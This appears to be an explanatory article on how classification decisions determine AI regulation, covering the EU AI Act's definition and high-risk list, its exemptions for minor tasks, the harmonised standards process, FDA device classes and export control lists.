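# How classification decisions shape the regulation of AI risk

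## How a category decides which rules apply

In law, classification is the decision that a thing belongs to a category with its own set of rules. Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely by classifying it. Most legal duties apply to an AI system because it falls into a more specific category, such as high-risk systems under European Union law, medical devices, or items that need an export licence. Duties can differ a great deal between categories, so companies, advocates and governments all have reasons to attempt reclassification, which means moving a system from one category to another.

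In *Sorting Things Out*, which covers cases from disease codes to racial classification under apartheid, Bowker and Star (1999) argued that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They thought this was unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they considered it an ethical choice because categories bring advantage to some people and suffering to others. Zoning is a simple example, since classifying a district as industrial or residential affects later economic decisions about it. Many of the book's cases concern the sorting of people, and it offers no evidence on how well any AI category works. It is still a useful reminder that people chose where to draw each line and could have drawn it elsewhere.

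### From definition to duty

The legal regimes that matter for AI differ in detail, but each has a definition, a test that someone applies to a particular thing, a category, the duties that follow from that category, and someone who can contest the result.

The EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, classifies products in steps. A product must first meet the definition of an AI system, which depends on whether it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act does not cover software that doesn't do this. The next test most commonly concerns the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) has in mind, judged from its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If that purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the system is generally classified as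 high-risk, and the provider must then manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system.

Providers assess for themselves whether their AI systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that police products on sale, supervise these assessments. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act.

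The effect of a dispute depends on where in the chain it arises. A company that denies its software infers anything is disputing whether the software meets the definition of an AI system, and if it wins, the Act does not apply to the software. A company that admits to selling an AI system for recruitment, but argues that the system only schedules interviews, is disputing how the test applies. If it wins, it may still owe other duties under the Act.

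### Tiers, classes and lists

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. The top tier is prohibited practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet the Act's requirements. The third tier is systems with transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is minimal-risk and almost unregulated, apart from a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. The tiers can overlap. For example, a company whose chatbot interviews job applicants may have to meet the high-risk requirements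 and also tell applicants that it is a chatbot. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different products, have separate rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) research note, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

American law classifies medical devices by product type. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. Class I devices pose the least risk and are subject only to general controls, and about three-quarters of them can be sold without first notifying the agency. Class II devices are also subject to special controls, and their makers usually have to file a premarket notification, called a 510(k). Class III devices are described in FDA training slides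 as sustaining life, implanted in the body, or posing a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Most of them need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device starts in Class III by default, though its maker can ask the agency to place it in Class I or II. Classification also depends on intended use. A scalpel is for cutting tissue, but a label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" gives it a more specialised use. A salesperson can also convey such a use orally.

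A control list names goods, software and technology that exporters may not send abroad freely. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page describes the main intergovernmental lists for conventional arms and related goods. The arrangement's 42 member states, including the United States and Russia, agree by consensus on one list of munitions and another of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Each state then applies the lists through its own law and decides for itself on particular exports. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, identifies listed dual-use items by a code based on what the item is and its technical parameters. Under the procedure in BIS's *Classify your item*, an unlisted item goes into a residual category that needs no licence in most situations, but may need one if the buyer, the use or the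 destination is restricted.

### One model sold four ways

Suppose a company trains one language model and sells it as four products. All four use the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

A model used as a writing aid faces light rules. The provider of a system that generates text must in principle mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect where it came from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out an exception for systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Grammar and spell-checking qualify, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The law therefore treats a tool that corrects a paragraph differently from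 one that writes it, even when the same model does both.

A job applicant might paste a CV and a job advertisement into the model and ask for improvements. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, places this use outside the high-risk list because the candidate controls the tool and the employer's selection process has not begun. If the company instead sells the model to the employer to score the applicants and name the top five, it becomes high-risk, because point 4(a) of the European Union's *Annex III* covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. This holds even if a recruiter may override the ranking, since the Commission looks at whether the scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is not high-risk, under an exception for narrow procedural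 tasks. That distinction looks slight in practice, since recruiters who search a database are also filtering candidates, and a good deal may depend on how the search orders its results.

A buyer can also make a product high-risk without the seller's involvement. A firm that buys the writing aid and adapts it to rank applicants takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the original seller is then no longer the provider of that system. The seller must still hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

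As a diagnostic aid, the model is first a medical device, and in the EU the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) governs it. The AI Act adds a second layer of rules if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside body to check it. The European Commission reads the Act as requiring both conditions. For medical devices, that means roughly Class IIa and above in the MDR's risk classes, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Fimea's *Using artificial intelligence in medical devices*, guidance from the Finnish medicines agency, mentions among the added requirements a quality management system specific to the AI and continuous risk management that extends to fundamental rights and bias in the data. In the United States, the same product would raise the question of whether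 it is a device at all, and the FDA has a separate test for software to decide this.

The AI Act does not apply to the model when it is a targeting aid for an army, so the use most likely to kill someone carries none of the Act's duties. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes the exclusion, which covers systems that companies sell or armies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion reflects the limits of EU power over defence more than any judgment about danger. In the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, legislators called public international law the more appropriate framework. Export controls fill part of the gap. The Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list covers items specially designed for military use and related software, so the company might need an export licence that it would never need for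 a spell-checker. Because the exclusion is limited to systems "exclusively" for these purposes, the Act would still apply to a version of the same tool for ordinary police work.

If the model counts as general-purpose, its developer has the same duties under that separate track for all three civilian products, because those duties apply whatever anyone builds with the model.

### Who classifies

Legislators and regulators make most of the binding general decisions about classification. The European Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Act's definitions and tiers, and they empowered the Commission to amend the list of high-risk uses itself, through delegated acts. In the United States, the FDA assigns types of medical device to classes. Intergovernmental groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists, which take effect only through national law. Courts later settle what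 the wording means.

Makers probably classify more individual products than everyone else combined. A provider decides whether its own system is high-risk. An American exporter may work out the code for its own product, get it from the manufacturer, or ask BIS for an official answer. A device maker can look its product up in the FDA database, or pay a fee for a formal determination. This is cheap for governments and quick for companies, but the company making the decision also bears the burden of a strict classification, so it matters who checks. Under the 2026 amendments, if a model's own developer sells the CV ranker, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise it. If another firm builds an identical ranker on that model, a national authority usually supervises it.

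Standards bodies, such as ISO and IEC internationally or CEN and CENELEC in Europe, agree on technical definitions and methods but seldom make the binding decision. The European bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. This helps the company show how it complies with requirements the law already imposes on it. Standards bodies can still affect the outcome by delivering standards late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament research note gives the missing standards as one reason why legislators postponed the high-risk duties. Those duties now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

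### Four ways to change a classification

A company can change a system's category by altering the product. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only adjusts heating schedules is not a safety component, provided that the worst result of failure is a cold room or a higher bill. Presumably, adding an independent cut-off so that no fault in the AI could create the hazard would also move the combustion system out of the category. Regulators should welcome this kind of reclassification because it reduces the danger as well as the duties.

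Where classification depends on intended purpose, a company can try to change its product's category by rewriting the instructions and advertisements, which is much easier than changing the software. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the company's examples or product positioning promote them. A provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, risks having those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose.

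Changing the definition requires legislation. The AI Act always defined a safety component partly by its safety function, and in 2026 legislators specified that the maker must intend the component to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. They added that AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. These amendments may have moved some products into a different category without any change to their code or marketing.

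The last way is to change the list. Bowker and Star observed that altering an official category is usually cumbersome, and the formal steps support this. When the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list by delegated act, for instance, either the Parliament or the Council can block it within three months. But with enough political will, a list can be changed quickly. In the same 2026 regulation, the European Union moved machinery from one section of the AI Act's list of product laws to another, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. It did so two years before the high-risk duties for such products were due to begin.

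## How standards bodies' definitions become law

Legislators and regulators often start from another organisation's text. They may copy a definition into a statute or borrow a risk scale for their guidance. EU law can also give legal effect to a technical standard that remains a separate document. The effect on a product depends on what a legislator or regulator does with the text, as it does with the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists and the World Health Organization's disease classification.

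### Copying the definition of an AI system

The AI Act's definition of an AI system comes almost word for word from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD is not strictly a standards body, and the AI recommendation that contains the definition is not legally binding.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning, logic-based systems, statistical methods, and search and optimisation, which would have covered much ordinary software. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the Act, the OECD's members revised their 2019 definition, which had described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. They dropped the reference to humans and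 added "content" to the list of outputs, which suited generative models. They also specified that a system infers how to produce its outputs. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December, and Article 3(1) closely follows the revised OECD text.

| Element | OECD definition (2023) | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | Same words |
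| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same words |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same words |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments | Same list |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
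| Adaptiveness | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD observed in a separate sentence that AI systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness. EU legislators moved both traits into the definition itself, so a system must be designed for some degree of autonomy to qualify. It does not have to adapt after deployment, because the legislators wrote only that it "may" do so.

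Inference usually separates AI from other software. In the Act's preamble, legislators excluded systems that only carry out rules written by people. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a spreadsheet that gives them two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, and a manager chose those numbers. The spreadsheet is presumably not an AI system, so the Act does not apply to it. A program that learns the points from records of past hires is a high-risk AI system, although the spreadsheet could easily be more unfair.

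The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some programs that many computer scientists would call AI, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and rates each position with a formula, without learning from data. The 2021 draft would have covered it as a search method. Such a program arguably infers its next move from the board, and a court may eventually have to decide whether it does.

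Legislators could have used a standards body's definition instead. ISO and IEC had published an AI vocabulary in 2022, which still refers to human-defined objectives. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists this vocabulary among the two bodies' major AI standards. In the preamble, legislators cited international convergence as a reason to stay close to the work of international organisations, and the OECD's text had the advantage that governments had already agreed to it.

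### Borrowing a risk scale for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum is a voluntary group whose members include the FDA and the European Commission. In 2014 it published a way to categorize software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information matters to their care. Category IV has the greatest potential impact.

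| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A suspected stroke is a critical condition because doctors must quickly distinguish a clot from a bleed, and a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding. Software that analyses these patients' brain scans is in Category IV if doctors choose the treatment based on its diagnosis. If it only moves urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, it drives clinical management and is in Category III. A tool that only collects the patient's earlier scans and lists treatment options informs clinical management and is in Category II. A maker could therefore lower the category by giving the software a smaller role for the same patients and disease.

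The Forum's categories have no legal effect until a regulator uses them. EU guidance relates them to Rule 11 of the MDR, which assigns medical software to a risk class. In a 2017 companion document, the Forum used the categories to suggest how much clinical evidence and independent review a product needed. The US FDA issued this document as its own guidance in December 2017 and withdrew it in January 2026.

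No device changed class as a result, because statute and regulation set American device classes and FDA guidance is not binding. But manufacturers lost an official American reference for matching the amount of evidence to the risk, although they can still read the Forum's original. The FDA could drop the borrowed guidance on its own, whereas the EU would have to amend the AI Act to drop the OECD's definition.

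### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission starts by requesting standards. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials observe its work. They explain the law and review drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. When a draft is ready, the standards bodies open it to comments in a public enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. The Commission then assesses the finished standard, checking, for example, that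 the tests are reproducible and that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

Citation of a standard creates the presumption of conformity. In its 2025 request, the European Commission explained that the presumption covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, to the extent that the standard deals with them. Those requirements include risk management, training data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider may comply without using the standards, but it then has to show for itself that, for example, its logging is good enough.

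Article 6, which legislators wrote, determines whether a system is high-risk. Whether the system follows a harmonised standard does not affect that classification, so a CV ranker that meets every standard is still high-risk.

Standards can affect who checks a high-risk system. The provider of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, may do its own conformity assessment if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do such checks. Some product laws give manufacturers a similar choice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the 2026 amendments, confirms in its preamble that manufacturers keep that choice when their product contains high-risk AI.

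Regulators can reject a standard because its definitions differ from the law's. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing management standard for AI, could meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It rejected the standard because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO and IEC define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice tends to mean uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A recruitment firm could manage every risk to its business and still overlook the harm to applicants it wrongly rejects.

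JTC 21 instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), has a section of terms relating to the AI Act, so in this case the standards bodies took definitions from the law.

### How late standards moved the deadlines

JTC 21 had trouble early on. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, reported that standards committees had often struggled to agree on the scope of new work. By April 2025, according to Euronews (2025), CEN and CENELEC expected standards due that August to take until 2026. In October they announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the public enquiry. JTC 21 will deal with any comments in the next version. The two bodies called this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves time but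 could mean publishing a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The Commission can still refuse to cite such a standard.

The Commission then proposed to change the law, in a package launched on 19 November 2025. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for people following JTC 21, reported the launch. Under the proposal, the Commission would first have to decide that standards or other support were available. The high-risk duties would begin six months after that decision for listed uses such as recruitment, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If no decision came, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

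This made sense, because it is hard to comply with requirements before anyone has worked out the technical details. But companies could not have known the starting date far in advance, and it would have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked. The Parliament and the Council dropped the link and turned the two final dates into fixed ones. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, this gave listed uses 16 months more than the original date of 2 August 2026. Regulated products got an extra year, from 2 August 2027.

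In the preamble to the amendments, legislators attributed the postponement to late standards and to member states' delays in setting up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

The postponement left the same systems classified as high-risk, but a company can sell a CV ranker until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Some of these products may never have to meet them, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly.

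EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Between those dates, CEN and CENELEC wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". That seems overstated, because the standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work, as Article 17 requires, and most of the standards about the AI system itself are unfinished.

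In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published standards included competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. The standards on human oversight, bias and dataset quality were still drafts, as was CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which had gone out for enquiry in May. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached enquiry on 7 May, about eight months late, and publication is planned for January 2027. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, reached enquiry on 28 May, more than 15 months late, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

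EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At the same pace, the logging standard would gain legal effect around the end of August 2027, giving providers about three months to use it before the first high-risk duties begin. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if a finished standard is inadequate. It told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

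### Who writes the standards

Who sits on JTC 21 matters because its members can affect how much it costs a company to have a product in the high-risk category. If they agree that a light test for bias is enough, every provider that follows the standard saves money.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. According to a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025, by contrast, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission cited these results in its reply to the Ombudsman.

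Both counts could be roughly right. A self-employed consultant might appear as independent in the questionnaire and as corporate in Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Respondents to the questionnaire may also differ from the full membership. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

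The Commission defended industry's central role by arguing that the work needs highly technical people and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a reasonable argument for having engineers from AI companies on the committee, but a weaker one for keeping their employers' names private.

Other interests also receive some funding. The Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC for standards work in all fields. Small Business Standards, which also receives EU funding, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

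Two judgments of the Court of Justice bear on how open the process should be. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone fill that damaged a building and was covered by a harmonised standard. The Court held that such a standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it and compliance is voluntary. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Commission had refused to give two non-profits copies of four harmonised standards on toys and nickel, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must be able to read the law.

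Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both judgments when it complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the public to see JTC 21's minutes and working documents, its experts' affiliations, and the names of consultants' clients. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the duty to disclose doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It also pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Its reading of the judgments seems plausible, since both concerned standards the Commission had already cited. But a draft open for comment doesn't show which company proposed a clause or who objected to it.

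In a letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). The inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). Anjinho still asked the Commission to improve the transparency of how these bodies develop AI standards, a request her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

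## Classification by stated purpose: the EU's list of high-risk uses

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes into the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, where a system's classification depends on what its provider intends it for. A company could sell the same statistical software to banks for scoring borrowers, which is on the list, and to shops for forecasting sales, which is not.

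### Eight areas

Annex III names eight areas, but a system is high-risk only if it serves one of the specific uses listed within them. In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission describes this list of uses as exhaustive.

| Area | Main uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive attributes, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
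| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing the right level of education, detecting forbidden behaviour |
| Employment | Recruiting, deciding on terms, promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks by personal traits, monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Deciding who gets public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, prioritising emergency calls |
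| Law enforcement | Assessing who may offend or become a victim, polygraphs, evaluating evidence, profiling people in investigations |
| Migration and borders | Polygraphs, assessing the risk that travellers pose, helping to examine visa and asylum applications, identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

Small differences in whom a system assesses can take it off the list. The list includes software that scores an individual's credit but not software that scores only companies. The Commission also excludes a credit check on a business owner who personally guarantees a loan to her company, because the company is the main beneficiary. The same check would be a listed use if she applied for a loan of her own.

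Classification also depends on whom the system is used for. An accounting firm that screens for money laundering to meet its own legal obligations acts for itself, so the Commission does not count its software as a law enforcement system. That could change if the police asked the firm to do some of their screening.

### Reading a system's purpose

The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose, which regulators determine from the provider's own materials, from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, so the classification does not depend on whether anyone has used the system yet. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to review the output. The Commission points out that human oversight is one of the duties that come with that category.

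Classification by stated purpose is fairly easy to apply to a product that does one thing, but a general-purpose chatbot can do most of the things on the list. The European Commission addresses such systems in paragraph 12 of the draft, which treats high-risk uses as part of a broadly marketed system's purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

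If a company's terms of service forbid using its chatbot for hiring decisions, but its website shows a personnel department using it to shortlist applicants, the terms alone do not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category. The company would have to state the same limit clearly and concretely in all its materials, from contracts to advertisements.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions in their marketing, and warns that the Commission may have made it hard to exclude such uses.

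BSA, a software industry group, asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses and keep intended purpose as the test. The Act's wording partly supports this request. Legislators used foreseeability to define misuse, which is outside the intended purpose, so a regulator who inferred a system's purpose from its foreseeable uses would confuse two terms that the Act defines separately.

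In the blog post *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas dismisses as a strawman the industry argument that paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk just because it can perform high-risk tasks. That seems right as a reading of the draft, because the disputed sentence elaborates on the one before it, which concerns providers that market their systems broadly without excluding high-risk uses. But nearly every use on the list is feasible and foreseeable for a capable chatbot, so the sentence hardly narrows anything, and the Commission could probably delete it without losing much.

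Even without that sentence, two equally capable chatbots could be in different categories because one company wrote its marketing more carefully. To stay out of the high-risk category, that company would have to stop advertising to personnel departments. Some employers might adapt its chatbot to rank applicants anyway, and they would then take on the provider's duties, although they know much less about how the model works.

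The Commission missed the deadline for its guidelines, which was 2 February 2026 according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission first asked for comments by 23 June, then extended that to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of 2026. There was no sign of one by early December.

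### The exemption for minor tasks

A system on the list can avoid the high-risk category if its task is minor enough. Article 6(3) sets four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. The European Commission does not accept a general argument that a system is harmless. For example, the maker of a CV ranker could not win an exemption by proving that its rankings are accurate and fair, because none of the conditions concerns either. The Commission also interprets the conditions narrowly, because it holds that an exempt system should not materially influence a decision's outcome.

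A system can be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for. A system that scans visa files, puts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates also qualifies. It would lose the exemption if it hid documents or labelled some "less useful", because that would be a value judgment that could affect the official's decision.

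The next condition covers systems that improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as a program that polishes the wording of a written decision. According to the Commission, legislators chose "improve" over "review", so the system may refine the result but not replace it with a materially different one. Its changes must not affect anyone's rights, legal position or economic position. A system that flags contradictions in a benefits decision can therefore be exempt, but one that corrects the amount probably cannot, even if the correction is right.

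A system may also detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading. This condition gives the system a larger role than the others do, because its findings can lead someone to change a decision. But the original assessment must already be complete, and a person must properly review it before changing anything. The software may flag an essay that a teacher marked unusually harshly, but it may not propose a new mark based on the teacher's past grading.

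The last condition covers tasks that prepare for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files. A system that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions meets this condition, but one that recommends whether to grant a particular claim does not, because the Commission regards a specific recommendation as playing a decisive role.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgment about them.

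The rule protects everyone the system evaluates, including people it was not mainly built to assess. The Commission describes a tool that checks whether a company's recruiters are departing from their past hiring patterns. Such a tool would normally be exempt under the condition for past decisions, but this one is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A similar audit that uses anonymised records and does not assess individual recruiters is exempt.

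The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concluded that the exemption offers "limited relief" to organisations hoping to get their workplace systems out of the high-risk category. That seems fair for tools that help employers choose between people, but the exemption is still useful for tools that handle paperwork.

### Working through a recruitment tool

Suppose a company sells employers a program that reads CVs and copies each applicant's degrees and past jobs into a database. The company would work through the test roughly as follows:

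1. The program learned from examples how to find these details, so it is an AI system.
2. Its purpose is to help with recruitment, which is a listed use under point 4(a) of Annex III.
3. It only organises information, so it meets a condition for exemption. The European Commission gives almost exactly this example.
4. It processes personal data but does not evaluate anyone, so it is not profiling.

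The program is therefore exempt, and it would stay exempt if the company added some features. It could convert degrees into standard categories, as long as it does not give them any weight. It could also check an official register to confirm that an applicant for a legal job belongs to the bar, because bar membership is a plain fact.

If the program starts to score applicants or list the best five, it becomes high-risk. It now evaluates individual applicants, so it no longer meets any of the conditions for an exemption. It also uses their personal data to predict how well they would do the job, which is profiling and would rule out an exemption on its own.

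Search tools are harder to classify. The Commission exempts a CV database that recruiters can search, but it classifies another search tool as high-risk. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the tool searches social media, job boards and the agency's own CV database for matching profiles and produces a shortlist. A recruiter looking for people with five years' experience in accounting could get much the same list from either product. The Commission may have had only simple keyword search in mind for the exempt database, but it did not say so.

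The draft also describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision for preparatory tasks. The mistake doesn't change the result, because either condition is enough, but it suggests that even the Commission finds the conditions hard to tell apart. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group, warned in its consultation response that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application of the Act, according to CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

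A program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt from the high-risk category. In the Commission's contrasting example, the program generates the required qualifications itself, which makes it high-risk. The Commission reasons that job requirements strongly influence who gets hired, and a program that learned them from past recruitment could repeat old discrimination.

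A company might try to avoid the category by splitting a ranker into several modules that each do something minor. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

BSA also objected to this part of the draft, arguing that a low-risk system should not become high-risk merely because another company builds it into a high-risk one. This objection seems stronger than the one about paragraph 12. A firm that sells a tool for reading dates in documents can't know that a customer will use it in a CV ranker, and the Act already makes whoever turns a system into a high-risk one responsible as its provider. The Commission could meet most of the objection by limiting the rule to companies that split up their own product or knowingly supply a part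 for a high-risk use.

### Documenting and registering an exempt system

An exempt system does not have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, but its provider must record its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's purpose and explain why that purpose is a listed use, which condition for exemption the system meets and why the system does not profile anyone. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment at any time. If they disagree, they can require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

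In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. The European Parliament and the Council kept registration, and in the preamble to their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the form, so providers no longer have to enter a short summary of their grounds for the exemption or the member states where the system is available.

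This saves companies very little work, since they still have to write the full assessment, but it makes the database less useful to the public. A rejected job applicant who looks up an employer's CV tool can see which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied.

A company that decides its product falls outside the listed uses does not have to register it or document an exemption. The Commission considers a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements to be outside the list, along with a chatbot that answers new employees' questions about company policies. Companies with a borderline product therefore have a reason to argue that it is not a listed use before they consider claiming an exemption. Authorities would also find such a product harder to check because it would not be in the database.

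### Adding and removing uses

The Commission must review the list every year and can change it by delegated act. Under Article 7, any use it adds must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission says it can also add or modify conditions for the exemption. Changing those conditions could reclassify many systems at once without changing Annex III.

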